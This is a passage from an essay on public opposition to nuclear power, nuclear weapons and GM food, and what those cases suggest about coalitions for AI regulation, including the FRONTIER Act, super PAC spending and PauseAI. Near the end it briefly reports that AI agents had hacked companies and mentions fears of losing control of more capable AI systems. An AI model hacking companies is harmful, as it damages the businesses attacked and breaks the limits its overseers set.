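The movement against nuclear power also included people protecting their livelihoods. In 1975 winegrowers and farmers at Wyhl, in southwestern Germany, occupied the site of a planned reactor, partly because they feared that steam from its cooling towers would spoil their vineyards. Students from nearby Freiburg joined them, and the reactor was never built.

Other opponents had moral reasons. Some thought it wrong to leave later generations with waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, and some rejected nuclear power because of its connection with nuclear weapons. Safer reactors would not have resolved either objection. Opposition also became an identity, and opponents had a badge, produced in dozens of languages, with a smiling sun and the words "Nuclear power? No thanks".

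In Germany, the anti-nuclear movement helped to create the Greens, a party that formed in 1980, entered the national parliament in 1983 and joined the government in 1998. In 2002 the Greens and their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lifetimes in 2010, then reversed itself after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 and set new closing dates. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023.

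By then the public had changed its mind. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% called the phase-out a mistake and 34% thought it right. The rule stayed in force after it lost majority support because energy companies had spent a decade preparing to close the plants and could not easily change course in one winter.

Americans never had a comparable party. In 1976 Californians rejected an initiative to restrict nuclear power by about two to one. *Science policy by referendum* (Hensler and Hensler, 1981) found that most of the Californians surveyed knew very little about nuclear plants, and that what they knew had almost nothing to do with whether they liked nuclear power. Opposition was not part of a broader ideology, and people's social background did little to predict it. So opposing nuclear power was probably not a mark of identity for ordinary voters at the time. They may still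 have been thinking about consequences, since people can fear an accident without knowing how a reactor works.

The Californian opponents lost the vote, but shortly before the election the state legislature had barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. In 1983 the US Supreme Court let the ban stand. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but the court accepted that California's concern was the cost of unsolved waste problems, which is a matter for the states. The economic argument won in court even though few people had marched against nuclear power because of its effect on utility budgets.

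Economic conditions as well as protest stopped reactor construction. Utilities canceled every American reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, largely because costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

Support for nuclear power later recovered. In March 2025, 61% of Americans favored it, one point below the record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Opponents had been a majority only once since 1994, in 2016, when natural gas was cheap. Gallup suggests that inflation after 2021 helped bring supporters back. The price of natural gas should not matter to people who reject nuclear power on principle, so many of those who changed sides had probably been weighing costs and benefits all along.

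In 2025, 74% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats favored nuclear power, a much clearer divide than Hensler and Hensler's findings would suggest. But the latest figures suggest that party loyalty may now matter less. In March 2026, Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reported that 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, a record for that question. The share of Democrats who did had risen ten points in five years, which left a ten-point gap between the parties, the smallest for any of six energy sources.

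Local resistance has softened less. Even among people who want more emphasis on nuclear power, only 71% favor a plant in their own area. Technology companies have become some of nuclear power's most important customers because their data centers need so much electricity. A town that blocks a data center may therefore reduce demand for nuclear power, which an earlier generation of protesters tried to stop.

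### The vote for a nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread quickly, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In the fall of 1982, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot, in the District of Columbia and in all but three of 37 cities and counties. These places held about a third of the American electorate. Jagoda's *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (1982) reported that the November votes averaged 60% in favor and 40% against. Arizona was the only state to reject the freeze, with 41% in favor.

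None of these votes could freeze nuclear arsenals. In Kearney, Nebraska, the measure passed with 50.4% and only required the city clerk to write to President Reagan, two cabinet secretaries, Congress and the state legislature. Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)* describes a version that also proposed using the savings for tax cuts and human services. It passed with 66%. New Jersey voters could support peace and lower taxes at no cost to themselves.

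If people vote expressively about any technology, they should do so on a nuclear weapons freeze. Feigenbaum, Karoly and Levy (1988) tested this in *When votes are words not deeds*. They expected owners of capital who cared about outcomes to favor nuclear weapons and so oppose a freeze. The votes did not fit that prediction, and income did not have the effect they expected from self-interest either. They concluded that people follow moral judgments over their interests when doing so has no personal consequences.

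That conclusion depends on a narrow view of people's interests. A nuclear war would destroy capital too, so an owner of capital who thought a freeze made war less likely had a strong selfish reason to vote for one. The test also can't detect sociotropic motives, and fear of nuclear war is highly sociotropic. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Nuclear Freeze* attributes the growth in support to frustration with stalled arms control talks, which seems to be a complaint about results.

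Some invented but modest numbers illustrate how much a person who cared about others could achieve with such a vote. Suppose that 10 million people voted yes and together reduced the chance of a war that would kill 100 million Americans by one in a million. That would save 100 lives on average, or a hundred-thousandth of a life per voter. If preventing a death is worth about $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, each yes vote did $100 worth of good. No threshold matters much in an advisory vote, because politicians notice whether support is 55% or 70%. Every vote can therefore add a little pressure, even when the result is certain.

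The voters' other choices offer better evidence that many of them were taking a stand. In 1980, activists in western Massachusetts put a freeze on the same ballot as the presidential election. Reagan, who had promised a military buildup, won 33 of the communities that voted on the freeze, and 30 of those also approved it, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Many people presumably voted for both. Republicans did something similar in November 2026 when they opposed data centers and still voted for their party. But the freeze votes need not have been expressive, since these voters may have wanted a freeze and cared more about inflation.

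Wittner's list of groups in the nuclear freeze coalition includes 25 national labor unions, associations of nurses and school administrators, and every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations. Evangelical Christians favored a freeze by more than three to one in a Gallup poll that Maar cites, although the television preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned hard against it. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, the largest political demonstration in the country up to that time.

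The movement then shrank almost as fast as it had grown. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Press coverage fell sharply after 1983. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group. Yet the movement lost momentum and the issue lost salience while most people still supported a freeze. Support averaged 72% in five polls in 1983, virtually the same as in 1982.

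Maar gives two reasons why the nuclear freeze did not decide the 1984 election. Politicians adopted the popular word "freeze" but watered down its meaning, and in 1983 Reagan announced a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which let him claim to be the one protecting people from nuclear war. Maar also found White House memos recommending similar tactics, with one assistant arguing that the administration could win over freeze supporters only by adopting their language.

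But the movement's decline may have a simpler cause. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, notes that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982. It was already falling in November 1983, when nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. People who had joined out of fear had less reason to keep attending meetings as their fear eased. The timing of the decline could therefore fit either an instrumental movement or an expressive one that faded when peace rallies went out of fashion.

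Some historians say the freeze succeeded without ever being adopted. In December 1982, Congress held up money for the new MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the movement and calls this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapons program. Wittner goes further, pointing out that Reagan began saying a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, shortly after the freeze reached Congress. In the fall of 1983, as protests spread, Reagan told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985, often met leaders of the Western peace movement and said his thinking had absorbed their demands. By the early 1990s, both countries had stopped testing and had cut their arsenals.

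There is good evidence that the antinuclear movement affected what the Reagan administration said, because the administration's memos show officials working out how to answer it. The movement's effect on treaties is harder to establish. Some biographers argue that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years, and the Soviet Union had economic reasons to disarm. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* credits the movement with undercutting support for Reagan's buildup, but calls the connection between the movement's success and Reagan's one of the hardest questions to resolve.

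Even a modest effect would mean that votes cast to make a statement can change policy. A president facing reelection can't tell whether the 66% in New Jersey were voting expressively, and has to plan for the possibility that they were not. But any gains from the freeze movement depended on a few leaders, and later leaders could undo them. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that removed medium-range missiles from Europe, but it ended in 2019.

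### Genetically modified food

European restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops have lasted much longer than the protests that produced them. American GM soybeans reached European ports in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef. Consumers had just learned to distrust official assurances about food. Environmental groups, small farmers and Green parties campaigned against GM crops, and supermarkets took GM products off their shelves.

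From 1998 the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops for about six years. It then required a safety assessment and approval for every GM crop, and labels on food that contained more than a trace of one. Since 2015, member countries have been able to ban growing approved crops, and more than half have done so on all or part of their territory. Moral conviction probably helped sustain the opposition, since most opponents in Germany and France say they would oppose GM food whatever its consequences.

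It also helped that shoppers gave up little under the restrictions. The first GM crops saved farmers time and pesticide but offered no benefit that people eating them would notice. Europe did not ban GM animal feed, where a ban would have been expensive. Its livestock farmers import huge quantities of GM soy, and the meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it need no GM label. The rules are starting to loosen. In December 2025, negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of them.

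American opponents of GM food asked for less but had more trouble getting it. Proposition 37, on the California ballot in November 2012, would have required labels on most food with GM ingredients. The Los Angeles Times' *California's Prop. 37 food labeling initiative trailing badly* lists its backers as the organic food industry, consumer groups and health-conscious shoppers, who pointed out that about 60 countries already required such labels. The measure began the campaign season with a lead of nearly two to one, according to PBS SoCal's *Why Prop 37 Failed*, but lost with 48.6% in favor and 51.4% against (*Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling*, 2012).

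During the campaign, opponents told voters that labeling would add hundreds of dollars a year to a family's grocery bill. The state estimated only the government's costs, which ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars to just over $1 million a year, or at most about three cents per Californian. Whether labeling would have raised grocery prices much depends on whether companies would have added the labels or switched to more expensive ingredients that didn't require them.

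The low-cost theory doesn't predict that people would stop supporting labels when they learned that labels could raise grocery bills. About 12.5 million people voted. By the rough rule used for Ruth's town, each had about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of casting the deciding vote, so a $400 rise in a family's grocery bill should have weighed about a fortieth of a cent in the voter's decision. That is too little to deter someone who enjoyed standing up to the food industry. If the prospect of higher bills did change people's votes, they were either voting as if the decision were theirs alone or cared about everybody's grocery bills, and in both cases they were thinking about consequences. The early lead was weak because voters had not yet heard the case against labels, which can happen to people with any motive.

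Supporters of the measure offered another explanation, that they were outspent. Food Safety News' *Lies, Dirty Tricks and $45 Million Kill GMO Labeling in California* reports that biotechnology, pesticide and food companies spent more than $45 million against it, while the Yes side raised almost $9 million. In WGBH's *California Rejects Labeling of Genetically Modified Food* (2012), an organizer says her side couldn't afford enough television time to make a difference. Biofortified's *Why Did Proposition 37 Fail* (2012), by a critic of the measure, disputes that spending explains the result, although it also describes a large lead collapsing to a near tie in the last month.

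The two explanations are hard to separate, because the money paid for the advertisements about prices. Separating them would take a campaign in which the price argument reached voters without the large budget, or the budget went to some other argument. Later votes didn't provide one. Similar measures failed narrowly in Washington State in 2013 and Oregon in 2014, but companies outspent supporters there too. It seems that a two-to-one lead was not enough to hold against a well-funded opponent with a simple claim about household costs.

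Labels eventually came through legislation. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014, and food companies that didn't want a different rule in every state turned to Congress. In 2016 Congress overrode Vermont's law with a national standard that companies had to follow from 2022. The standard let them use a symbol or a scannable code instead of words on the package.

### What lasted, and where AI differs

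Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these movements are well known partly because they were large and dramatic. Other cases would lead to a different conclusion. Leaded gasoline and asbestos also had opponents, and most rich countries banned both after evidence of harm built up.

At least in these cases, motive alone didn't decide which rules lasted. The Swing rioters had the plainest material grievance but got no law, since they had no vote and the government had an army. A third of the electorate voted on the nuclear freeze, but it never took effect. The rules that lasted made restriction the default, so supporters of the technology had to act to change it. Germany set closing dates for its reactors, California barred new reactors until the waste problem was solved, and the EU prohibited each GM crop until it had approved it. A freeze needed a president to negotiate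 it and would have needed constant public pressure. A data center ban that stays in force until a town repeals it is more like the German closing dates, while a six-month moratorium is more like the freeze.

AI differs from all four technologies in that so many of its critics knowingly choose to use it. Most American adults have used a major AI tool. The public never used nuclear weapons, people who marched against nuclear power used electricity from reactors but couldn't distinguish it from other electricity, and most Americans eat GM ingredients without thinking about it. The Luddites are the closest parallel, because they spent their working lives at knitting frames and wanted a say in how employers used them. Many people who use AI and want it regulated are asking for roughly the same thing.

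People's own use of AI could weaken the opposition in two ways. First, someone who writes with a chatbot every day can tell at once what they would lose if a law removed it, whereas a Californian in 2012 had no way to check whether labels would cost hundreds of dollars. Second, trying AI can make people less keen to limit it, as it did in the British ChatGPT experiment.

On the other hand, the American workers who use AI most are also the most afraid of losing their jobs to it. Threshing machines never gave laborers reason to admire and fear them at the same time. AI also keeps changing, whereas a threshing machine did much the same thing in 1830 as in 1810, so people had time to work out what it meant for them.

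So far, the measures Americans like best have hardly affected the AI products they use. Safety standards apply to developers, and people who vote to block a data center can still use ChatGPT.

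## Do coalitions for AI regulation hold together if their support is expressive?

A majority for regulating AI could fall apart if its members lost interest, decided that the government had done enough, quarreled over the text of a bill, or settled for a law that does very little. Political scientists and economists have theories about each of these outcomes, and expressive motives matter much more in some of the theories than in others.

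### Four theories

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem for years before a dramatic event alarms everyone else. The public then demands a quick solution, learns what it would cost, and becomes discouraged or bored as another problem takes over the news. Downs thought this most likely when a problem hurts only a minority, when many people benefit from whatever causes it, and when it has stopped being exciting. AI meets the first two conditions, since few people have lost a job to it so far and most adults use it. But it is still exciting, and the share of Americans who told Navigator pollsters that it should be a priority tripled between December 2025 and October 2026.

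Downs's issue-attention cycle doesn't depend on expressive motives. Irene the bookkeeper has limited time, so she could stop following AI policy while still wanting the law. Downs also noticed that agencies founded at the height of public attention tend to keep working after it fades, which gives supporters a reason to get a law passed early.

Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, compared the public to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). In his model, demand for more of a policy is

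R = P* − P

where P* is the level people want, P is the level they have, and R is how much more they ask for. Suppose people want rules of strictness 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and live with 2. They will ask for 5 more points. If a law raises the level to 5, they will ask for only 2 more, and the campaign for further rules loses much of its energy although nobody has changed their mind. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defense and social spending, where support for increases fell after spending rose.

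If opinion is thermostatic, demand for regulation falls as rules tighten and rises as they loosen. This requires people to care about what the government does, so it fits instrumental motives best. Tomas the organist would go on condemning machine-made hymns however strict the rules became. Navigator's figures don't show demand falling yet, since support for more regulation rose during 2026 while California's law on advanced models took effect and Illinois passed a stricter one. But federal policy was moving the other way. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025, and *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier 2026) says it told the administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. A thermostatic public would respond to that by demanding more regulation.

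Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes an alliance behind laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited from having no competition for a day. Politicians could give the Baptists' reasons in public and take the bootleggers' money in private. The bootleggers' motive was purely instrumental. The Baptists may have wanted less drinking, or they may have wanted a law that condemned Sunday drinking. The alliance is more stable in the second case, because Baptists who wanted less drinking might stop supporting the laws if they saw how much the bootleggers were selling.

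The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that when a worried public and an organized industry disagree about regulation, the public often gets a law, but officials apply it the way the industry wants. Passing the law reassures people, and they stop watching. Someone like Tomas, who supported the law to put something on record, has what he wanted on the day it passes. But Irene might also stop watching, because checking whether a law works takes effort and her own checking would change nothing.

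Edelman's argument also changes how the thermostat works, because people respond to the policy they think they have. If a law raises the actual level of regulation from 2 to 3 but the public believes it rose to 7, demand for more disappears.

### Sixty voters and one bill

In a hypothetical poll of 100 voters, 60 say they support "regulating AI". Fifteen of them want independent testing of advanced models, 20 want to protect jobs, and 25 want somebody to stand up to the technology companies. Suppose Congress then proposes a law that would require testing and override the states' own AI rules (preemption).

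The law gives the 15 what they asked for. The 20 get nothing from it and lose state rules that might have helped them, so they will refuse to support it unless it also protects jobs, perhaps by requiring a year's notice before a company replaces staff with AI. The 25 want to know whether the law is a defeat for the companies, and they rely on leaders they trust to tell them.

| | Leaders call it a sell-out | Leaders call it a victory |
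|---|---|---|
| Testing law alone | 15 | 40 |
| Testing law with job protection | 35 | 60 |

The same 60 people can supply anything from 15 to 60 votes, and only one of the four possible totals is a majority. The job protection would cost companies money, so they would fight it. Calling the law a victory is easy, so the 25 people this attracts are the easiest supporters to win. They are also the easiest to lose, since a single hostile speech could drive them away.

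The result depends on how many of the 25 judge the bill for themselves. If 10 of them read it and object to freeing companies from state rules, the best case falls from 60 to 50, which is no longer a majority.

Some of the 40 voters who never wanted regulation may run businesses and prefer one national rule to fifty state rules. If 15 of them join, the testing law alone gets 55 votes as long as leaders call it a victory, and Congress doesn't need to include job protection. The 20 voters who wanted job protection would then have helped put AI on the agenda and gotten nothing for it.

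A legislator also has to consider how many of the 60 would remember the vote. In Navigator's October survey, 21% named AI as one of their five priorities. At that rate, about 13 of the 60 might hold the vote against the legislator.

### Ninety-nine to one

In the spring of 2025, Republicans added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI to President Trump's tax and spending bill. They later changed it so that only states that held off on regulating AI could get certain federal subsidies. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority of big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

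Opponents of the ban on state AI regulation had little in common. They included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that the governors defended the right of states to make their own rules, and that parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to protect other children. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, spoke for children and for Nashville's entertainers, whose voices a state law protects from AI imitation. The music business had a commercial interest in that law, while the parents' motive was moral, so this was an alliance of the kind Yandle described, although both partners were open about what they wanted.

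Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the ban on state AI laws, tried to split the coalition by offering Blackburn a five-year version with exemptions for child safety laws and Tennessee's law on voices. She agreed, then withdrew and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the whole provision. Blackburn cited problems with the language, while Cruz blamed "outside interests". Critics had pointed out that the exempted laws could still fall if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so someone who cared only about results had reason to withdraw. She may also have heard from allies who would have called the deal a sell-out.

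The margin is weak evidence of how firmly senators held their views. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the amendment was going to pass, so a senator could vote for it to look good without affecting the outcome. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that just hours earlier it had looked as if the ban might survive. The low-cost theory has only weak support from experiments on ordinary voters, but it fits the last 40 or so senators rather well.

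A coalition that wants to block something only has to agree that it is bad. The senators who voted to strike the state AI moratorium from the budget bill already disagreed about what should come next. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes a statement by Ed Markey, a Democrat, that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities". Cantwell welcomed the vote partly because it would let senators work on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. In March 2026 Blackburn published a draft bill that would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. So she had probably objected to the terms of the ban, not to preemption itself.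 She named her draft the Trump America AI Act, which suggests that loyalty to the president may also have played some part.

### When there was a text to argue about

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law much like the one in the example. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as a material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Federally licensed independent organizations would audit these developers. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

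The reactions below come from Roll Call and from the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

| Who | Reaction to the June draft |
|---|---|
| Alliance for Secure AI (AI safety) | Liked the audits and the focus on catastrophic risk; opposed preemption |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (AI safety) | Called preemption a "generational mistake" |
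| Unions of teachers and flight attendants | "Hard no"; called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense |
| Tech Oversight Project (campaigns against big technology companies) | Said the bill traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws for nothing |
| Public Citizen (consumers) | Said the rules were just words without federal staff to enforce them |
| NetChoice (technology companies) | Said the audits could put trade secrets at risk |
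| Chip Roy (conservative Republican in the House) | Called preemption a "non-starter" |

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although three of the draft's six sponsors were Democrats.

The invented example made the sponsors' task look easier than it was, because it assumed that people who want testing would accept preemption. The safety groups, which wanted testing more than anyone, did not. Their objection was about consequences, since they expected to get more from the states over the next few years than the bill offered. ARI had begun running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts earlier the same week. A paper from Lori Trahan's office (2026) also defended the bill by its consequences, arguing that state attorneys general would share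 enforcement of the federal rules, so the public wouldn't have to rely on Washington alone.

Even careful readers had trouble working out what the draft would do. The Washington Examiner reported that the bill would not override certain state laws, including Illinois's new law on advanced models, but Roll Call quoted a document from Trahan's office that said the Illinois law would be "federalized", along with those of California and New York. The two outlets also differed on whether the maximum fine was $1 million per violation or per day. Whatever their motive for wanting regulation, people without time to read the 269-page draft had to rely on someone else's account of it.

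Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act. It would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, leaving states in charge of child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because it preempted too much state law, but backed the new bill after the sponsors narrowed it, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, a release from Trahan's office. Irene would have done the same. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, another group that campaigns for AI safety, called the new version "meaningfully better" but wanted further changes.

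ARI was harder to satisfy. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, pointed out that the private auditing system would take years to build, while state laws would lose their force immediately. The new version took less power from the states than the earlier proposal, but did so permanently because the three-year limit on preemption was gone. These objections are also instrumental, and the sponsors could meet most of them by changing dates.

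The people who praised the bill were not the ones who had struck out the moratorium. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes praise from safety groups, think tank researchers and the Alliance for a Better Future, an ally of the industry's main election fund. It quotes no union or children's safety group, though Trahan's office chose whom to quote, so other supporters may exist. The new bill also reworked only the June draft's commerce provisions, which seems to leave out those on the workforce. If so, the sponsors found allies much as the example suggests, by adding people who want a single national rule and doing without people who want to protect jobs.

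Neither side has won. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committees on July 23, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state laws since December 2025, and argues that no president or agency can erase those laws without Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

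### Modest laws and a voluntary promise

States have passed only modest laws on advanced AI models. In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for catastrophes they had failed to take reasonable care to prevent, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a general pattern in which the strictest bills failed and those that mirrored what companies already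 did became law.

A law that tells companies to do what they already do sounds like Edelman's symbolic policy, in which supporters see a law signed and the industry carries on as before. But a written duty still matters when a company would like to stop, and the laws have become stricter. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a news site. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. Campaigners who had been satisfied by a symbolic law in California would not have sought audits in Illinois. But the campaigners are a few hundred people who follow the subject for a living, whereas Edelman was writing about the general public.

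The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a better candidate for a symbolic measure because its commitments are voluntary. If it had reassured the public, demand for regulation should have dropped soon afterwards. In Navigator's survey from early October, 66% still wanted more regulation, and the share who made AI a priority had risen five points since September. This is a weak test because most respondents had probably not heard of the accord. A better test will be possible soon, since Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31. If the auditors start work and publish their findings, the accord will have been more than symbolic.

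### What the election money bought

Companies and their investors could afford to keep pressing their case when the public lost interest, and they prepared to do so. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state rules (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

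Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $44.4 million in the field from groups that want stricter AI rules and $27.9 million from groups that favor rapid development. Stan's total, from a different tracker, is somewhat higher at $79 million. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the largest network in favor of rules.

Anthropic may be a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, a supporter of regulation that stands to profit from it. It competes with OpenAI for staff and customers (WYSU 2026), and Leading the Future's backers say that regulation protects established companies. The laws in question make that less likely, because they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and so do not hold back start-ups. They could still burden a large rival that has spent less on safety. Yandle's theory doesn't require insincerity,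 and Anthropic's leaders may both believe in the rules and expect to profit from them.

The most expensive contest between the two sides was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

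Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered in November. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most of its other money went to candidates who were going to win anyway. Of the 28 candidates it had backed during the primary season, 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same approach in cryptocurrency companies' main fund, Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks such funds get their influence mostly from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the defeats have reduced that influence.

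Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance set out to make the AI industry's support a liability for candidates, and all ten candidates they opposed lost. Gage points out that these defeats don't show that voters punished AI money, since most of the ten were Republicans in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and nearly every Republican in a close race was in trouble. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is harder to attribute to a Democratic wave.

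The results for Public First's candidates may matter more for the coalition's future. Public First backed candidates from both parties so that AI regulation would not become associated with only one. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, so safety groups now have fewer Republican allies in Congress than they spent money to elect. This could help make regulation a partisan issue, which so far it mostly isn't.

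### Conviction and the people who turn up

Expressive supporters also have less reason than instrumental ones to leave the work of passing a law to others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that large groups with a shared interest often fail to organize because everybody benefits from a law whether or not they helped to pass it.

Suppose that speaking at a hearing raises the chance of a law by one in 100,000. If the law would save Irene $20,000 in wages, her speech is worth 20 cents to her, and she would have to care about many other clerks to make the trip worthwhile. A company that expects the law to cost it $1 billion would gain $10,000 from lowering the odds by the same amount, enough to pay a lobbyist for a few days. Tomas gets what he wants just by speaking, so he will still come when the odds are hopeless.

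The psychologists Linda Skitka and Christopher Bauman found in 2008 that Americans with strong moral convictions about candidates or issues were more likely to vote, even after accounting for how strongly they identified with a party. Absolute opponents of genetically modified food were also more willing than others to take part in activism. The parents who wrote to Congress during the fight over the moratorium had already lost their children, so they had little material interest of their own in the outcome. They may have had an instrumental motive, which was to save other people's children.

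The same conviction makes a coalition harder to lead once it has to negotiate. In *No Compromise* (2017), the political scientist Timothy Ryan found that people who see an issue in moral terms tend to oppose compromises on it and punish politicians who make them, and will even give up money to avoid going against their view. Such people are well suited to defeating a moratorium but make it harder to draft a bill. A coalition made up entirely of people like Irene would agree on a text easily, but its members wouldn't come to meetings.

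When few voters follow an issue, the people who draft the laws are those paid to be involved. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues when a September poll asked 1,502 registered voters what they cared about. The poll was done for an organization that Bores had founded. Gage describes a faction of "pragmatists" who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. At the webinar that Mills describes, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said he suspected some industry leaders of wanting rules that don't really bind them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that voters weren't angry about any one thing and mostly felt that the world was slipping out of their control. That feeling is hard to translate into a bill's provisions, but a law could easily soothe it just by having the right title.

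However, not all organized groups want weak laws. Safety groups wrote much of the detailed criticism that improved the FRONTIER Act, which they could do because they also have staff who read bills. When an issue has low salience, the drafting is left to organized groups, and on AI these now include groups that want audits.

The new Congress, which meets in January, will test whether these coalitions hold. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats will control it. Its members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote both of the California bills and may have to vote on whether federal law should override the one that passed. Many Democrats campaigned against technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races with advertisements attacking those companies, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Before the votes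 were in, Tech Oversight warned Democrats that a light-touch approach would be "a betrayal of their campaign promises". But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Democrats are well short of the two thirds they would need in each chamber to override him. A federal law will therefore need his signature, and his administration has been asking for preemption since 2025.

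## What can campaigners for AI safety do with public anger?

Campaigners for AI safety want above all to prevent disasters, such as people losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Most voters who are angry about AI are thinking of other things, including jobs, children, electricity bills and the people who run technology companies. Since 2025 campaigners have tried several strategies, each based on a guess about why people are angry. They have marched, joined forces with other opponents of AI, spent money on elections, and worked quietly with legislators and companies.

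### Marching for a pause

PauseAI, which began in 2023, holds legal protests to demand that companies stop developing more powerful models. Its first protest in Britain drew two people. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands signed up within about two weeks in September 2026. By then AI agents had hacked companies, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, had publicly warned that AI researchers believe AI could kill everyone. ControlAI, another group in London, asks supporters to write to their representatives and also briefs the representatives itself.

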